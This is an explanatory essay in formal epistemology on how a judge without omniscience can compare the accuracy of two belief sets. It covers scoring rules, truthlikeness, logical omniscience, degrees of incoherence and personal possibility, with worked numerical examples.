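# Judging the accuracy of beliefs from a chosen perspective, without assuming omniscience

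## Comparing two sets of beliefs

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, often want to say that one whole set of beliefs is more accurate, or closer to the truth, than another. Other people make the same comparison when a patient's two doctors disagree, a minister receives two economic forecasts, or a mathematician wonders whether to trust a computer's calculation over her own. No available judge knows every fact and everything that follows from the facts, which would make the comparison easy. The problem is what a judge with incomplete knowledge can establish about the accuracy of other people's beliefs, and which standard she should hold them to.

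### Credences, estimates and scores

Most formal work on the problem treats belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A person who is 70% sure that she switched off the gas has credence 0.7 that she did. Her credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, so that a logical truth gets 1, a contradiction gets 0, and "A or B" gets the sum of the credences in A and in B whenever A and B cannot both be true.

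People also have beliefs about quantities. An expectation function represents a set of beliefs as a best estimate of every quantity, where each estimate is the average of the possible values, weighted by credence. For an unseen roll of a fair die, the estimate is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5. Expectation functions also cover credences. A proposition corresponds to a quantity that equals 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, and the best estimate of that quantity is the credence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses expectation functions in *Towards formalizing universality*, where he tries to define what it means for one reasoner to be better informed than another. In a slightly simplified version of his notation, E1 and E2 are the belief sets being compared, and E is the one used to judge them.

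A scoring rule is a formula that turns a credence and the truth into a penalty. The most popular one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the credence and the ideal credence, which is 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. Credence 0.7 costs (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the proposition is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false. For a set of credences one adds up the penalties, and the set with the lower total is the more accurate. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), a survey of this literature, flips the sign and treats the score as a kind of utility. Nothing here turns on that.)

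The squaring matters because it makes the rule strictly proper. Under a strictly proper rule, anyone with coherent credences who uses them to calculate expected penalties will expect her own set to score better than any other set whose numbers she knows. The woman with credence 0.7 about the gas expects a Brier penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she keeps that credence and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 if she moves to 0.9, so she has no reason to exaggerate. With the unsquared difference she would have a reason, because her expected penalty would be 0.42 at 0.7 but only 0.30 at full certainty. Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, call beliefs under a rule like the unsquared one pathologically unstable, since a person could lower her expected inaccuracy by changing her mind without any new evidence.

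### Why nobody wins on every question

The simplest way to rank two belief sets would be to call E1 more accurate than E2 if E1 is closer to the truth on every question. *Towards formalizing universality* rejects this definition as "totally unachievable".

Even if one agent knows everything another knows and one more true fact, it can be less accurate on some questions. Suppose the die lands 2. One agent knows nothing about the throw and gives each face credence 1/6. Another has learned, truly, that the roll is even, and gives credence 1/3 to each of 2, 4 and 6. The proposition "the roll is 4 or more" is false. The uninformed agent has credence 1/2 in it, for a squared error of 0.25. The informed agent has credence 2/3, because two of the three remaining faces are 4 or more, for a squared error of about 0.44. The informed agent's estimate of the number rolled is also further from 2, at 4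 rather than 3.5.

The informed agent does better over the six outcomes together. Its penalties are (2/3)² for the true face and (1/3)² for each of two false ones, a total of 0.67. The uninformed agent's penalties are (5/6)² for the true face and (1/6)² for each of the other five, a total of 0.83.

The loss on "4 or more" is not specific to dice. Standard Bayesian learning sets the probability of every possibility the new fact excludes to zero and scales up the rest by the same factor. Any false possibilities that remain become more probable along with the true one, so the learner becomes more confident of some falsehood unless the fact leaves only the true answer. Here, credence in "the roll is 4" doubles from 1/6 to 1/3.

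Comparisons of outright beliefs, the kind one simply has or lacks, face a similar problem. The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to say that some false scientific theories are closer to the truth than others. He proposed that a theory is closer if it entails more truths without entailing more falsehoods, or fewer falsehoods without entailing fewer truths. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give the short argument in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*. Suppose A and B are both false, and A entails some truth *a* that B does not. Since A is false, it also entails some falsehood *f*. Then A entails the falsehood "*a* and *f*", but B does not, because otherwise B would entail *a*. For example, adding "Mars has two moons" to the false theory that there are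 nine planets adds a new truth, but also the new falsehood "there are nine planets and Mars has two moons".

The other half of the proof is similar. If B entails a falsehood *g* that A does not, then B also entails a truth that A does not, namely "if *f* then *g*", which is true because *f* is false. Popper's test therefore never ranks one false theory above another, which is a serious defect because he designed it to rank false theories.

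### What a total score needs

Adding up the penalties gave a sensible result for the die, but a total depends on which questions it includes, how much each one counts, and which scoring rule determines the penalties.

If the only question is whether the roll is 4 or more, the uninformed agent scores better. If we add the question of whether the roll is even, with equal weight, the informed agent gets no penalty on it and the uninformed agent gets 0.25. The informed agent then scores better overall, with a total penalty of 0.44 against 0.50. But if the question about 4 or more has over 9/7 times the weight of the question about evenness, the uninformed agent is ahead again, even though neither agent's beliefs have changed.

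The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) works through an example of Miller's that casts doubt on whether any list of questions is the natural one. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster is sure that it is cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake. Another is sure that it is cold, dry and still, which is three. Now call the weather "minnesotan" if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, and "arizonan" if it is hot exactly when it is windy. The questions "hot?", "minnesotan?" and "arizonan?" fix the weather as completely as the original three, and the true answer to each is yes. The first forecaster now makes three mistakes and the second makes one. When forecasters are certain of their answers, the Brier total is the number of mistakes, so their ranking by score reverses too.

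One could reply that "minnesotan" is a contrived word and "rainy" is not. That may well be right, but logic alone does not support it, since one can define "rainy" from "hot" and "minnesotan" in the same way that one defines "minnesotan" from "hot" and "rainy". Anyone who makes this reply must hold that some properties are more natural than others, and must know which ones.

Another solution is to score every combination of answers, so that the choice of vocabulary doesn't affect the result. For coherent credences, this only multiplies every Brier total by the same factor. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, note that the factor is 2 for three exclusive hypotheses. For the six faces of the die it is 16, and the two agents stay in the same order. The drawback is that the two forecasters in the weather case tie, even though one of them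 was right about the rain and the wind. Each is certain of one wrong kind of weather out of eight, so each gets a total of 2 over those eight.

It seems reasonable to penalize an error about the fundamental constants of the universe more than an error about the number of blades of grass on a lawn, and *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) therefore allows weights that differ by proposition. Fixed weights keep the score strictly proper, but Ben Levinstein has objected that the importance of a question can depend on how things turn out. Facts about a stranger's well-being matter much more to someone who will fall in love with that stranger than to someone who will never meet them. A judge would need to know part of the truth to set weights that vary in this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic utility reports that the score would no longer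 be strictly proper.

The comparison also depends on the scoring rule. Requiring strict propriety excludes some rules, but infinitely many remain, and they can disagree about which set of beliefs is more accurate. Lewis and Fallis describe a detective who gives credence 1/7 to Tom's guilt and 3/7 each to Dick's and Harry's. Tom is guilty. The detective finds evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two, so her credences become 1/4 for Tom, 3/4 for Dick and 0 for Harry. Her total Brier penalty rises from 1.10 to 1.13. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, and its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the credence in the true hypothesis. Under that rule, her penalty falls from 1.95 to 1.39.

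Lewis and Fallis think that the detective has plainly made progress and that a measure on which the detective's score doesn't improve is a bad one. They and Fitelson later looked for real cases. William Harvey's work on the circulation of the blood ruled out the theory that the liver continuously produces blood. For a scientist who had started with equal credence in three theories of the liver's function, the Brier total improves from 0.67 to 0.50. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 ruled out a stationary ether. Lewis and colleagues imagine a physicist who began with credence 0.04 in the truth, that there is no ether, and 0.48 in each of two ether theories. Her total worsens from 1.38 to 1.69, because most of the freed credence goes to the surviving false theory. The starting credences are the researchers' guesses at what a well-informed scientist would have thought, but the researchers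 show that the effect occurs for a large range of starting credences.

Defenders of the Brier score can reply that the detective's *expected* inaccuracy did go down when she took the evidence into account, and that she was unlucky in how it turned out. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* replies that the argument doesn't account for some false hypotheses being closer to the truth than others, and recommends scoring rules weighted to reflect this. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, finds the case against the Brier score "somewhat hasty". The dispute looks open, but for ranking belief sets it is enough that two respectable rules give opposite rankings for the same credences and the same culprit.

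Calculating all of these totals also required the answers, that the die had landed 2 and that Tom was guilty. One kind of comparison doesn't require them. If a set of credences is incoherent, then under any continuous, strictly proper score, some coherent set scores better in every possible case. For example, someone who gives credence 0 to each of three hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true, has a Brier total of 1 in every case, while someone who gives 1/3 to each has a lower, and so better, total of 0.67. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* points out that this result depends on the scoring rule, since the incoherent set does better under the unsquared difference, with a total of 1 against 4/3. The method also can't rank two different coherent sets, where it would be most useful, because each scores better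 in at least one possible state of the world. Ranking them therefore requires the facts.

### Three standards

The first possible standard is the truth. The best credences are then the omniscient ones, which assign 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, and a belief set is better the closer it comes to them. Scoring rules formalise this idea, and it may be correct as an account of what accuracy *is*. But people can apply the standard today only to questions that somebody has already settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on truthlikeness records an old complaint that people who can find out the truth do not need a measure of closeness to it, and people who cannot find it out have no way to apply the measure.

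A less demanding candidate is an ideal reasoner, who has only the evidence that real people have but makes perfect use of it. Before the throw, this reasoner knows no more about the die than anyone else. But the reasoner is certain of every digit of π, including those far beyond any that people have computed, because the digits follow from the definition of π. Such a reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning that they believe every logical truth and every logical consequence of their beliefs. Real judges are not, so when two people disagree about an uncomputed digit, a judge has to compute it to know which of them the ideal reasoner would side with.

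That leaves a standard the judge can consult, which is a chosen set of beliefs, even if it has gaps. The set of beliefs from which someone judges the accuracy of other beliefs is called a reference perspective. The simplest way to use one also answers the dilemma about truthlikeness. The judge works out how far a belief set would be from the truth under each possible answer, then averages these distances, weighting each by her own credence in that answer. She can compute this average, called an expected score, without knowing which answer is right.

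In the die example, a judge who has not seen the roll gives each face a credence of 1/6. Another person has credence 1/3 in each of 2, 4 and 6. If the judge takes these numbers for a mere guess, she expects them to total 0.67 if the roll is even and 1.33 if it is odd, which averages to 1.00. The uninformed agent, whose credences match her own, gets 0.83, which is lower and therefore better. Strict propriety guarantees this result, since a coherent judge always rates her own known numbers best. But if she knows that somebody looked at the die and truthfully told the other person whether the roll was even or odd, she expects his total to be 0.67 whichever it was. She then ranks him above the uninformed agent and above herself, even though she still has no idea what the die shows.

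So a judge can recognise that someone else is better informed without having the information herself. Her expected scores, like actual scores, still depend on the choice of questions, weights and scoring rule. *Towards formalizing universality* avoids that choice by considering, instead of a score, whether E would keep trusting E1's estimates after learning more about E1 and E2. The result is still relative to E, and Christiano calls the relation subjective.

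The question of how E1 and E2 compare from a given perspective E is easy to confuse with the question of why anyone should judge from E. Once the beliefs and the method of comparison are specified, the first question can be worked out, and people who think E is foolish can still agree on the answer. For example, an astrologer may correctly work out that, by her beliefs, a horoscope is a better guide to next year than an economist's forecast. That result does not yet give someone who doesn't share her beliefs about the planets a reason to prefer the horoscope.

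## The ideal reasoner as a standard, and the problem of logical omniscience

An ideal reasoner is a poor judge of anyone's beliefs about logic or mathematics because it is logically omniscient, even though it seems a better judge than an astrologer. Logical omniscience is also hard to leave out, because it follows from both standard formal theories of belief, one for beliefs that people either have or lack and the other for credences.

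### Where logical omniscience comes from

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed epistemic logic, the theory of outright belief, in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. It represents a person's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Someone who hasn't looked outside considers both rainy and dry worlds possible. A person believes a sentence if it is true in every world she considers possible.

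Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, shows how quickly omniscience follows. A logical truth is true in every world, so it is true in all the worlds the reasoner considers, and she believes it. If she believes both "A" and "if A then B", then both are true in all of those worlds, so B is too, and she believes B. This leads to the absurd consequence that anyone who knows the Peano axioms, the usual starting assumptions of arithmetic, knows every theorem that follows from them. Changing which worlds she considers doesn't help because, as Bjerring explains in a thesis on the subject, if every world makes all the logical truths true, the framework can model only logically omniscient agents.

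Real people miss much shorter inferences. Parikh cites a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball must cost 5 cents, not the tempting 10, but 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong. Parikh adds that we should be glad not to be logically omniscient. Most people have some beliefs that contradict each other, and since everything follows from a contradiction, anyone who believed all the consequences of such beliefs would believe everything.

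In probability theory, the first axiom gives credence 1 to every logical truth. The result for mathematical theorems takes a few more steps. Let A be the axioms of arithmetic joined into one statement, and let T be a theorem that follows from A.

1. A and not-T cannot both be true, so the credence in "A or not-T" is the credence in A plus the credence in not-T. No credence is above 1, so this sum is at most 1.
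2. "T or not-T" is a logical truth, so the credence in not-T is 1 minus the credence in T.
3. Putting these together, the credence in T is at least as high as the credence in A.

Anyone who is certain of the axioms must therefore be certain of T, however long its shortest proof is. The requirement is weaker when a conclusion depends on several uncertain premises, because their uncertainties add up. Someone with credence 0.9 in each of two premises needs a credence of only 0.8 or more in what follows from them jointly.

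The derivation does not depend on what the person has noticed. Whether A and not-T can both be true is a matter of logic, and the axioms of probability constrain her degrees of belief accordingly, even if nobody has found the proof. Some repairs replace "cannot both be true" with "cannot both be true as far as she has worked out", which changes the theory substantially.

On a small enough set of questions, an ordinary person can meet the full standard. Parikh imagines Jill, who has opinions about three sentences: that pandas live in Washington, that the philosopher Quine was born in Ohio, and that people at Harvard call rabbits "gavagai". She believes the sentence about pandas and thinks the other two are either both true or both false, which leaves two of the eight possible combinations of true and false. She can check any statement built from the three sentences against those two, and she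 believes it if it is true in both. She still has to do the checking, though, and every further sentence doubles the number of combinations. With 300 sentences, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. For arithmetic as a whole, there is no finite table to check.

### What the ideal reasoner makes of a guess

Suppose somebody who has no information about a die is certain that it landed 2. An ideal reasoner who hasn't seen the die either gives each face a credence of 1/6. The reasoner therefore expects the guesser's Brier total to be 1.67 (a 1 in 6 chance of 0 and a 5 in 6 chance of 2), compared with 0.83 for even credences. The reasoner judges the guesser's beliefs to be worse, which is sensible even if the die did land 2.

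The same reasoner has no such protection against guesses in mathematics. Take P = NP, an open problem in computer science that asks whether a computer that can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem can always find a solution quickly too. Suppose one program prints "P = NP" and another prints "P is not NP", both without doing any calculation. If we read the printed answers as beliefs, each program is certain of its answer.

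If the usual axioms of mathematics settle the question, then an ideal reasoner who accepts them has credence 1 in the right answer. (Gödel proved that no workable list of axioms settles every question of arithmetic, so even this reasoner may be uncertain about some mathematical questions.) One of the two programs then gets a perfect expected penalty of 0. A computer scientist who has spent twenty years on the problem and has credence 0.95 in the right answer gets 0.0025, which is slightly worse than the program that was right by luck.

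That verdict doesn't help anyone decide whom to believe, although it is correct in the sense that the program's answer is closer to the truth. The ideal reasoner was supposed to be more than a stand-in for the truth. In the die example, it could recognize the guess as a guess because it did not know the outcome.

The difficulty of computing an answer can't explain why the lucky program fails, because the program answers only a single question. Parikh illustrates the problem with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, then some sound formal system has it as an axiom, and in that system the proof is very short. If it is false, a single even number is enough to refute it. Similarly, if P versus NP has an answer, one of the two programs gives it almost instantly. Parikh concludes that complexity makes sense only for an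 infinite family of questions, and standards based on what limited programs can achieve have to take this into account. On a single question, the program and the computer scientist differ in how they arrived at their answers, which their scores don't measure.

Replacing the ideal reasoner with a more modest judge doesn't avoid the problem if the judge still has to be coherent. Let E be any coherent reference perspective that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. E may be ignorant about dice, rain and next year's economy, but it is still certain of every theorem T, by the derivation above.

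Further information can't change this. After learning some fact F, E's new credence in not-T is the old credence in "F and not-T" divided by the old credence in F. The numerator is 0, because E gives not-T a credence of 0 and "F and not-T" can't be more probable than not-T. Suppose E learns that another set of beliefs, E1, gives T a credence of 0.8. If E trusted E1 about T, E would move to 0.8, but E stays at 1. E can therefore trust E1 about everything only if E1 is also certain of every theorem. The same problem affects E's expected scores, because the penalty E expects for a credence of x in T is (1 − x)², which is exactly the penalty x actually gets.

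A coherent perspective is thus already omniscient about logic, however little it knows about anything else. A coherent E cannot share the uncertainty of a mathematician who wonders whether to trust a computer's calculation over her own, because E already has the result.

### Measuring the distance to the ideal

Many philosophers still accept the ideal as something to approximate. In *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, Zynda (1996) responds to Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga, who thought that appealing to ideal rationality makes the probability axioms either irrelevant to people or implausible as a demand on them. Zynda agrees that coherence is not an absolute requirement, but argues that it can still guide us if there is a sensible notion of getting closer to it. He develops a theory that ranks incoherent credences as more or less coherent. He compares coherence to a machinist's specification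 for a perfect cylinder. No lathe can meet it exactly, but it still explains why one part is better than another and why a better lathe would be worth having. In his dissertation, *Probability and Human Rationality*, he says that rationality requires us only to approximate ideals like coherence as closely as we can.

The ideal reasoner is a useful standard only if being closer to coherence has some benefit. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel (2017) measure how incoherent a set of credences is by its distance from the nearest coherent set, and show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy.

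Suppose a woman has credence 0.6 in a proposition p and 0.6 in not-p. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. If p is true, her Brier total is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If p is false, the two penalties swap places and the total is the same. The table shows what happens as she moves towards the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Credences in p and not-p | Brier total if p is true | Brier total if p is false | Squared distance from coherence |
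|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

She becomes more accurate at each step, and she can know this without knowing whether p is true. If we plot each pair of credences as a point, with p on the horizontal axis and not-p on the vertical axis, the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The truth is at one end of the line. Her point, (0.6, 0.6), is off the line, and the shortest route to the line brings her closer to both ends. By Pythagoras, her Brier total is the squared distance to the line, 0.02, plus the squared distance from there to either end, 0.50. Her incoherence score therefore equals the accuracy she is sure to gain by taking this route to coherence.

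Her bets improve too. If she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if p is true, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if p is false, she pays $1.20 and is certain to get back $1. A set of bets that she considers fair but that is certain to lose her money is called a Dutch book. With both credences at 0.55 she loses 10 cents, and with both at 0.5 she loses nothing. Staffel combines the two benefits in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). According to Konek's summary in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, she argues that anyone with incoherent credences can nudge them towards coherence in a way that is certain to make them both more accurate and less exposed to Dutch books. Konek thinks the strategy needs a small tweak, but he agrees with its aim, which is to show that the nudge makes credences better at representing the world and guiding action.

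This seems to meet Zynda's challenge for the woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.6. It also helps with the problem of judging other people, since we can criticise her credences without knowing anything about p.

### Where the measurement fails

"Closer to coherence" needs a measure of distance, and different measures can give different rankings. Suppose Ann has credence 0.6 in each of p and not-p, and 0.5 in each of q and not-q, where q is an unrelated proposition. Ben has credence 0.56 in all four. Ann is more incoherent if we add up the squared distances (0.02 against 0.0144), but Ben is more incoherent if we add up the plain distances (0.24 against 0.20).

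Dutch books can make either Ben or Ann look worse, depending on whether we measure the total loss or the loss per ticket. A bookmaker who sells each of them one $1 ticket on every proposition makes 24 cents from Ben and 20 cents from Ann, so Ben looks worse. But Ann looks worse per ticket, because the bookmaker can make 10 cents per ticket from her by selling her only the tickets on p and not-p, and can make at most 6 cents per ticket from Ben.

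Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares several measures, including distances, Dutch-book losses adjusted for the size of the bets, and a method based on coherent subsets of a person's credences. She argues that one Dutch-book measure and a matching distance measure are best. De Bona and Staffel find disagreements between measures useful, because a clash between a measure of incoherence and a measure of inaccuracy can be a reason to give up one of them. Someone already committed to the Brier score has a good reason to measure incoherence by squared distance. But the choice of scoring rule is itself disputed, as the case of Tom, Dick and Harry showed.

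Even with the measure fixed, a less incoherent person need not be more accurate. Compare the woman with 0.6 and 0.6 to a man who has credence 0.9 in p and 0.2 in not-p. He is less incoherent, with a squared distance of 0.005 against her 0.02. If p is true, his Brier total is only 0.05, but if p is false it is 1.45, nearly three times hers. The guarantee applied only to her moving straight towards the line, and his credences aren't on that path. The most he could have been certain of improving his total by is 0.005, while she could have been certain of improving hers by 0.02. This plausibly makes him better in some respect, but that is a further assumption, and it doesn't settle whose credence in p to adopt.

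Learning can also reverse the order. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021), argues that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent person's credences more or less coherent, depending on the data. Suppose a doctor has credence 0.5 that a test will be positive, but 0.3 that it will be positive and the patient ill, and another 0.3 that it will be positive and the patient well. Her credences about a negative result are coherent, with 0.5 that the test will be negative, 0.25 that it will be negative and the patient ill, and 0.25 that it will be negative and the patient well. Her squared distance from coherence over these six propositions is about 0.004. If the test is positive, the standard rule for updating divides 0.3 by 0.5 and gives her 0.6 for "ill" and 0.6 for "well", so the distance rises to 0.02. If it is negative, the same rule gives her 0.5 for each, and she is perfectly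 coherent.

Babic concludes that comparisons of rationality between incoherent people are too sensitive to luck. A defender could reply that incoherent people shouldn't use Bayesian updating. Babic concedes that it is unclear how they should revise their beliefs, but presents Bayesian updating as a plausible way. In any case, a standard meant to judge people by how well they reason again depends partly on luck.

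The guarantee of greater accuracy also depends on which cases count as possible. The table had one column for p being true and another for p being false. Some non-classical logics also allow a case where p and not-p are both true. In that case, credences of 0.6 in each get a Brier total of 0.32, while credences of 0.5 in each get 0.50, so becoming coherent would make the woman less accurate. Dethier (2021), in *Accuracy, probabilism, and the insufficiency of the alethic*, points out that the argument from accuracy to the probability axioms has to exclude cases like this, and argues that a concern for truth alone gives no reason to exclude them.

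Most people are willing to rule out true contradictions, but for an unproved theorem the argument has to rule out much more. Suppose that T follows from the axioms of arithmetic, that nobody has found a proof, and that a mathematician who is certain of the axioms has credence 0.7 in T and 0.3 in not-T. Her credences add up to 1 and would pass any check her colleagues could carry out. But the only coherent credences for someone who is certain of the axioms are 1 and 0, so her squared distance from coherence is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If the axioms refute T instead, the only coherent credences are 0 and 1, and her squared distance is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98.

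A colleague with 0.4 in T and 0.6 in not-T has a distance of 0.72 if T is a theorem and 0.32 if the axioms refute it. We can't tell which of the two mathematicians is closer to coherence without finding out whether T is true. The advice to move towards the nearest coherent credences is sound but useless, because neither of them knows whether that means raising or lowering their credence in T. The distance is also the same quantity as the Brier total, so the lucky program that prints the right answer about P and NP again gets a perfect score.

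The woman's case was different because anyone can see that p and not-p exclude each other. A judge can use distance from coherence as a standard to the extent that they already know the logical relations between the propositions, and a judge who is not logically omniscient may not know them all. Such a judge can use it to show that someone's beliefs about the next election are incoherent, but not to rank two careful mathematicians on an open conjecture. So the measure seems to need a perspective that leaves some logical questions open before anyone can use it to judge beliefs about them.

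### Whether the ideal is still the right one

A standard can be correct even if nobody can apply it, and several philosophers defend logical omniscience on this basis. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci says that a very popular view among Bayesians is that the requirement is correct as a claim about the ideally rational person. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015), Declan Smithies argues that our ordinary evaluations of rationality are consistent with the requirement and even give us a compelling reason to accept it. On his account, the justification for believing a logical truth comes from the logical facts themselves, not from anyone's experience of reasoning about them. A person therefore has justification to believe a theorem before she has found a proof, just as she has justification to believe that a ball costs 5 cents before she has done the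 sum.

This account allows a better answer about the lucky program. Someone can have good grounds for a belief without holding it *because* of those grounds, which is what a guesser does. An ideal reasoner is certain of every theorem for the right reasons, while the program shares only the certainty. A judge who wants to distinguish them has to look at how their beliefs came about, because the difference doesn't affect any score or distance computed from the credences alone.

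The strongest challenge to the ideal on its own terms comes from evidence about one's own reliability. Suppose a logician correctly proves a theorem, and a trustworthy doctor then tells her she has taken a drug that makes most people's proofs go wrong without their noticing. It seems reasonable for her to become less confident, but a coherent reasoner can't, because she must keep a credence of 1 in every theorem, whatever she learns. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper uses such cases to show that logical omniscience can conflict with the requirement to proportion one's beliefs to the evidence. He argues that refusing to become less confident would be dogmatic even for someone whose reasoning was infallible.

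Skipper thinks Smithies's response leads people to irrational beliefs about their own luck. For example, if the logician stays certain of the theorem and also accepts that her proofs are probably worthless, she has to believe she reached the truth by chance. The conflict also matters for judging others, since outsiders often have only evidence about a person's reliability.

Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* responds to the more basic complaint that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Carr answers that what someone ought to do depends on which circumstances we treat as fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6 p.m., but given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, but the second treats more of her circumstances as fixed. Likewise, a person ought never to forget any of her evidence,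 but given that she has forgotten some, her credences ought to fit what she remembers. Ideal norms are the ones we get when we don't treat any cognitive limitation as fixed.

The ideal requires people to know every logical truth, but not how the die landed. Carr defends this limit by arguing that a rule to believe every truth defeats itself. If p is true and you are uncertain of it, the rule requires you to believe both p and that you are uncertain of p. But once you are sure of p, the second belief is false. A rule to believe every theorem doesn't have this particular problem, because believing a theorem doesn't change any of the logical facts.

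Carr studies the ideal mainly because lower standards are partly conventional. In the paper's example, a character called Fictional Lagrange infers in a single step from the Peano axioms that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, so it can never lead from truth to falsehood, yet most of us would call him irrational or just lucky. Carr's explanation, which builds on work by Dogramaci, is that we ordinarily evaluate reasoning to make it safe to rely on each other's word. People can't check a leap like Lagrange's, so they settle on a small set of inference rules that they can check, and many other small sets would have worked just as well.

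The choice of which limitations to excuse looks just as arbitrary. We excuse people for slow calculation and limited memory, but not for bias or overrating their own driving, even though all of these are very common. Carr thinks any sharp line between the two groups could have been drawn elsewhere. Ideal norms avoid both choices because they allow every valid inference and excuse no limitations.

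This is a good reason to study the ideal, but it doesn't justify using the ideal to compare people. Fictional Lagrange is like the program that prints the right answer about P and NP, and his inference violates no ideal norm. The ordinary evaluators who refuse to trust him are responding to something that matters to them, even if convention sets the exact threshold for trust. Carr, who defends the ideal, also denies that the second-best set of beliefs must be the one closest to the best, which conflicts with the attempt to rank people by that distance.

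The economist Amartya Sen objected to ideal theories of justice by arguing that a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Carr replies that only the top of the epistemic scale is free of convention and context. Carr may be right, but E1 and E2 are both below the top, and a judge who has to choose between them still needs a way to compare them.

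## Perspectives that leave logical questions open

Someone deciding which of two careful mathematicians to believe about an unproved theorem needs a credence in it between 0 and 1. The axioms of probability rule this out if she is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. But if she dropped the axioms of probability, she could be 90% sure that 3,001 is prime and also 90% sure that it isn't, and expected scores calculated from such credences would mean very little. Since the 1960s, philosophers and logicians have looked for weaker rules that leave hard logical questions open but still require people's credences to respect the logic they have worked out.

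### Personal possibility

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking made an early proposal that starts from Dutch books. Parikh gives the example of Carol, who has credence 0.3 in X, 0.3 in Y and 0.8 in "X or Y". At her odds, a bookmaker can bet $3 on X, $3 on Y and $2 against "X or Y". If X or Y happens, he wins at least $7 and loses at most $5. If neither happens, he wins $8 and loses $6. Either way, he makes at least $2.

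Suppose that X is "the bridge will be closed on Saturday", Y is "the bridge will be closed on Sunday", and Carol has seen the third sentence only as "it is false that the bridge will be open on both days". If she hasn't noticed that this means "X or Y", she can't rule out that the third sentence is true and the other two are false. The bookmaker would then lose all three bets, $8 in total. So as far as Carol can tell, the bets are a gamble for both sides. Hacking saw that a Dutch book argument needs a list of the cases in which the person loses. The usual list includes only logically possible cases, and he replaced them with personally possible ones.

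A world is personally possible for someone if she has not yet ruled it out by looking, remembering, listening to other people or proving things. Each such world assigns true or false to every proposition she has a credence in, but these truth values don't have to be consistent with each other.

Richard Pettigrew applied the same idea to the argument that, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case. He counts the personally possible cases instead of the logically possible ones. The table compares Carol's Brier totals with those of an alternative.

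| Which of the three sentences are true | Carol (0.3, 0.3, 0.8) | Alternative (0.37, 0.37, 0.73) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| The third and exactly one of X and Y | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| All three | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Only the third | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Until Carol sees what the third sentence means, the last row is still possible for her. Her beliefs are more accurate than the alternative in that row, so the alternative gives her no reason to change. Once she understands the sentence, she can rule out that row, and the alternative is more accurate in every row that remains.

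Credences avoid being beaten in every personally possible world exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth values in those worlds. This holds for any continuous, strictly proper score that adds up the penalties. If Carol has noticed no connection between her three sentences, all eight combinations of true and false are open, and any three credences meet this condition. When she sees that the third sentence means "X or Y", four combinations remain. Her credence in it must then be at least as high as her credence in each of X and Y, and no higher than the sum of those two credences. If she also learns that the bridge can't close on both days, it must equal that sum.

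So Pettigrew's version requires a person to be certain of whatever is true in every world they have not yet ruled out, but requires no further certainty about logic. The mathematician with credence 0.7 in an unproved theorem and the colleague with 0.4 are both coherent, as long as each person's credences in the theorem and its negation add up to 1. We no longer need to know whether the theorem is true to judge their coherence, but their coherence doesn't help us choose between their credences.

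A logical discovery changes credences much as an observation does. Suppose somebody has credence 1/4 in X, 2/3 in Y and 3/4 in "X or Y", and understands how the three are related. These numbers imply credences of 2/12 in X and Y together, 1/12 in X alone, 6/12 in Y alone and 3/12 in neither. If she proves that X and Y exclude each other, she reduces the 2/12 to zero and divides the other credences by 10/12, which gives her 1/10 in X, 3/5 in Y and 7/10 in "X or Y".

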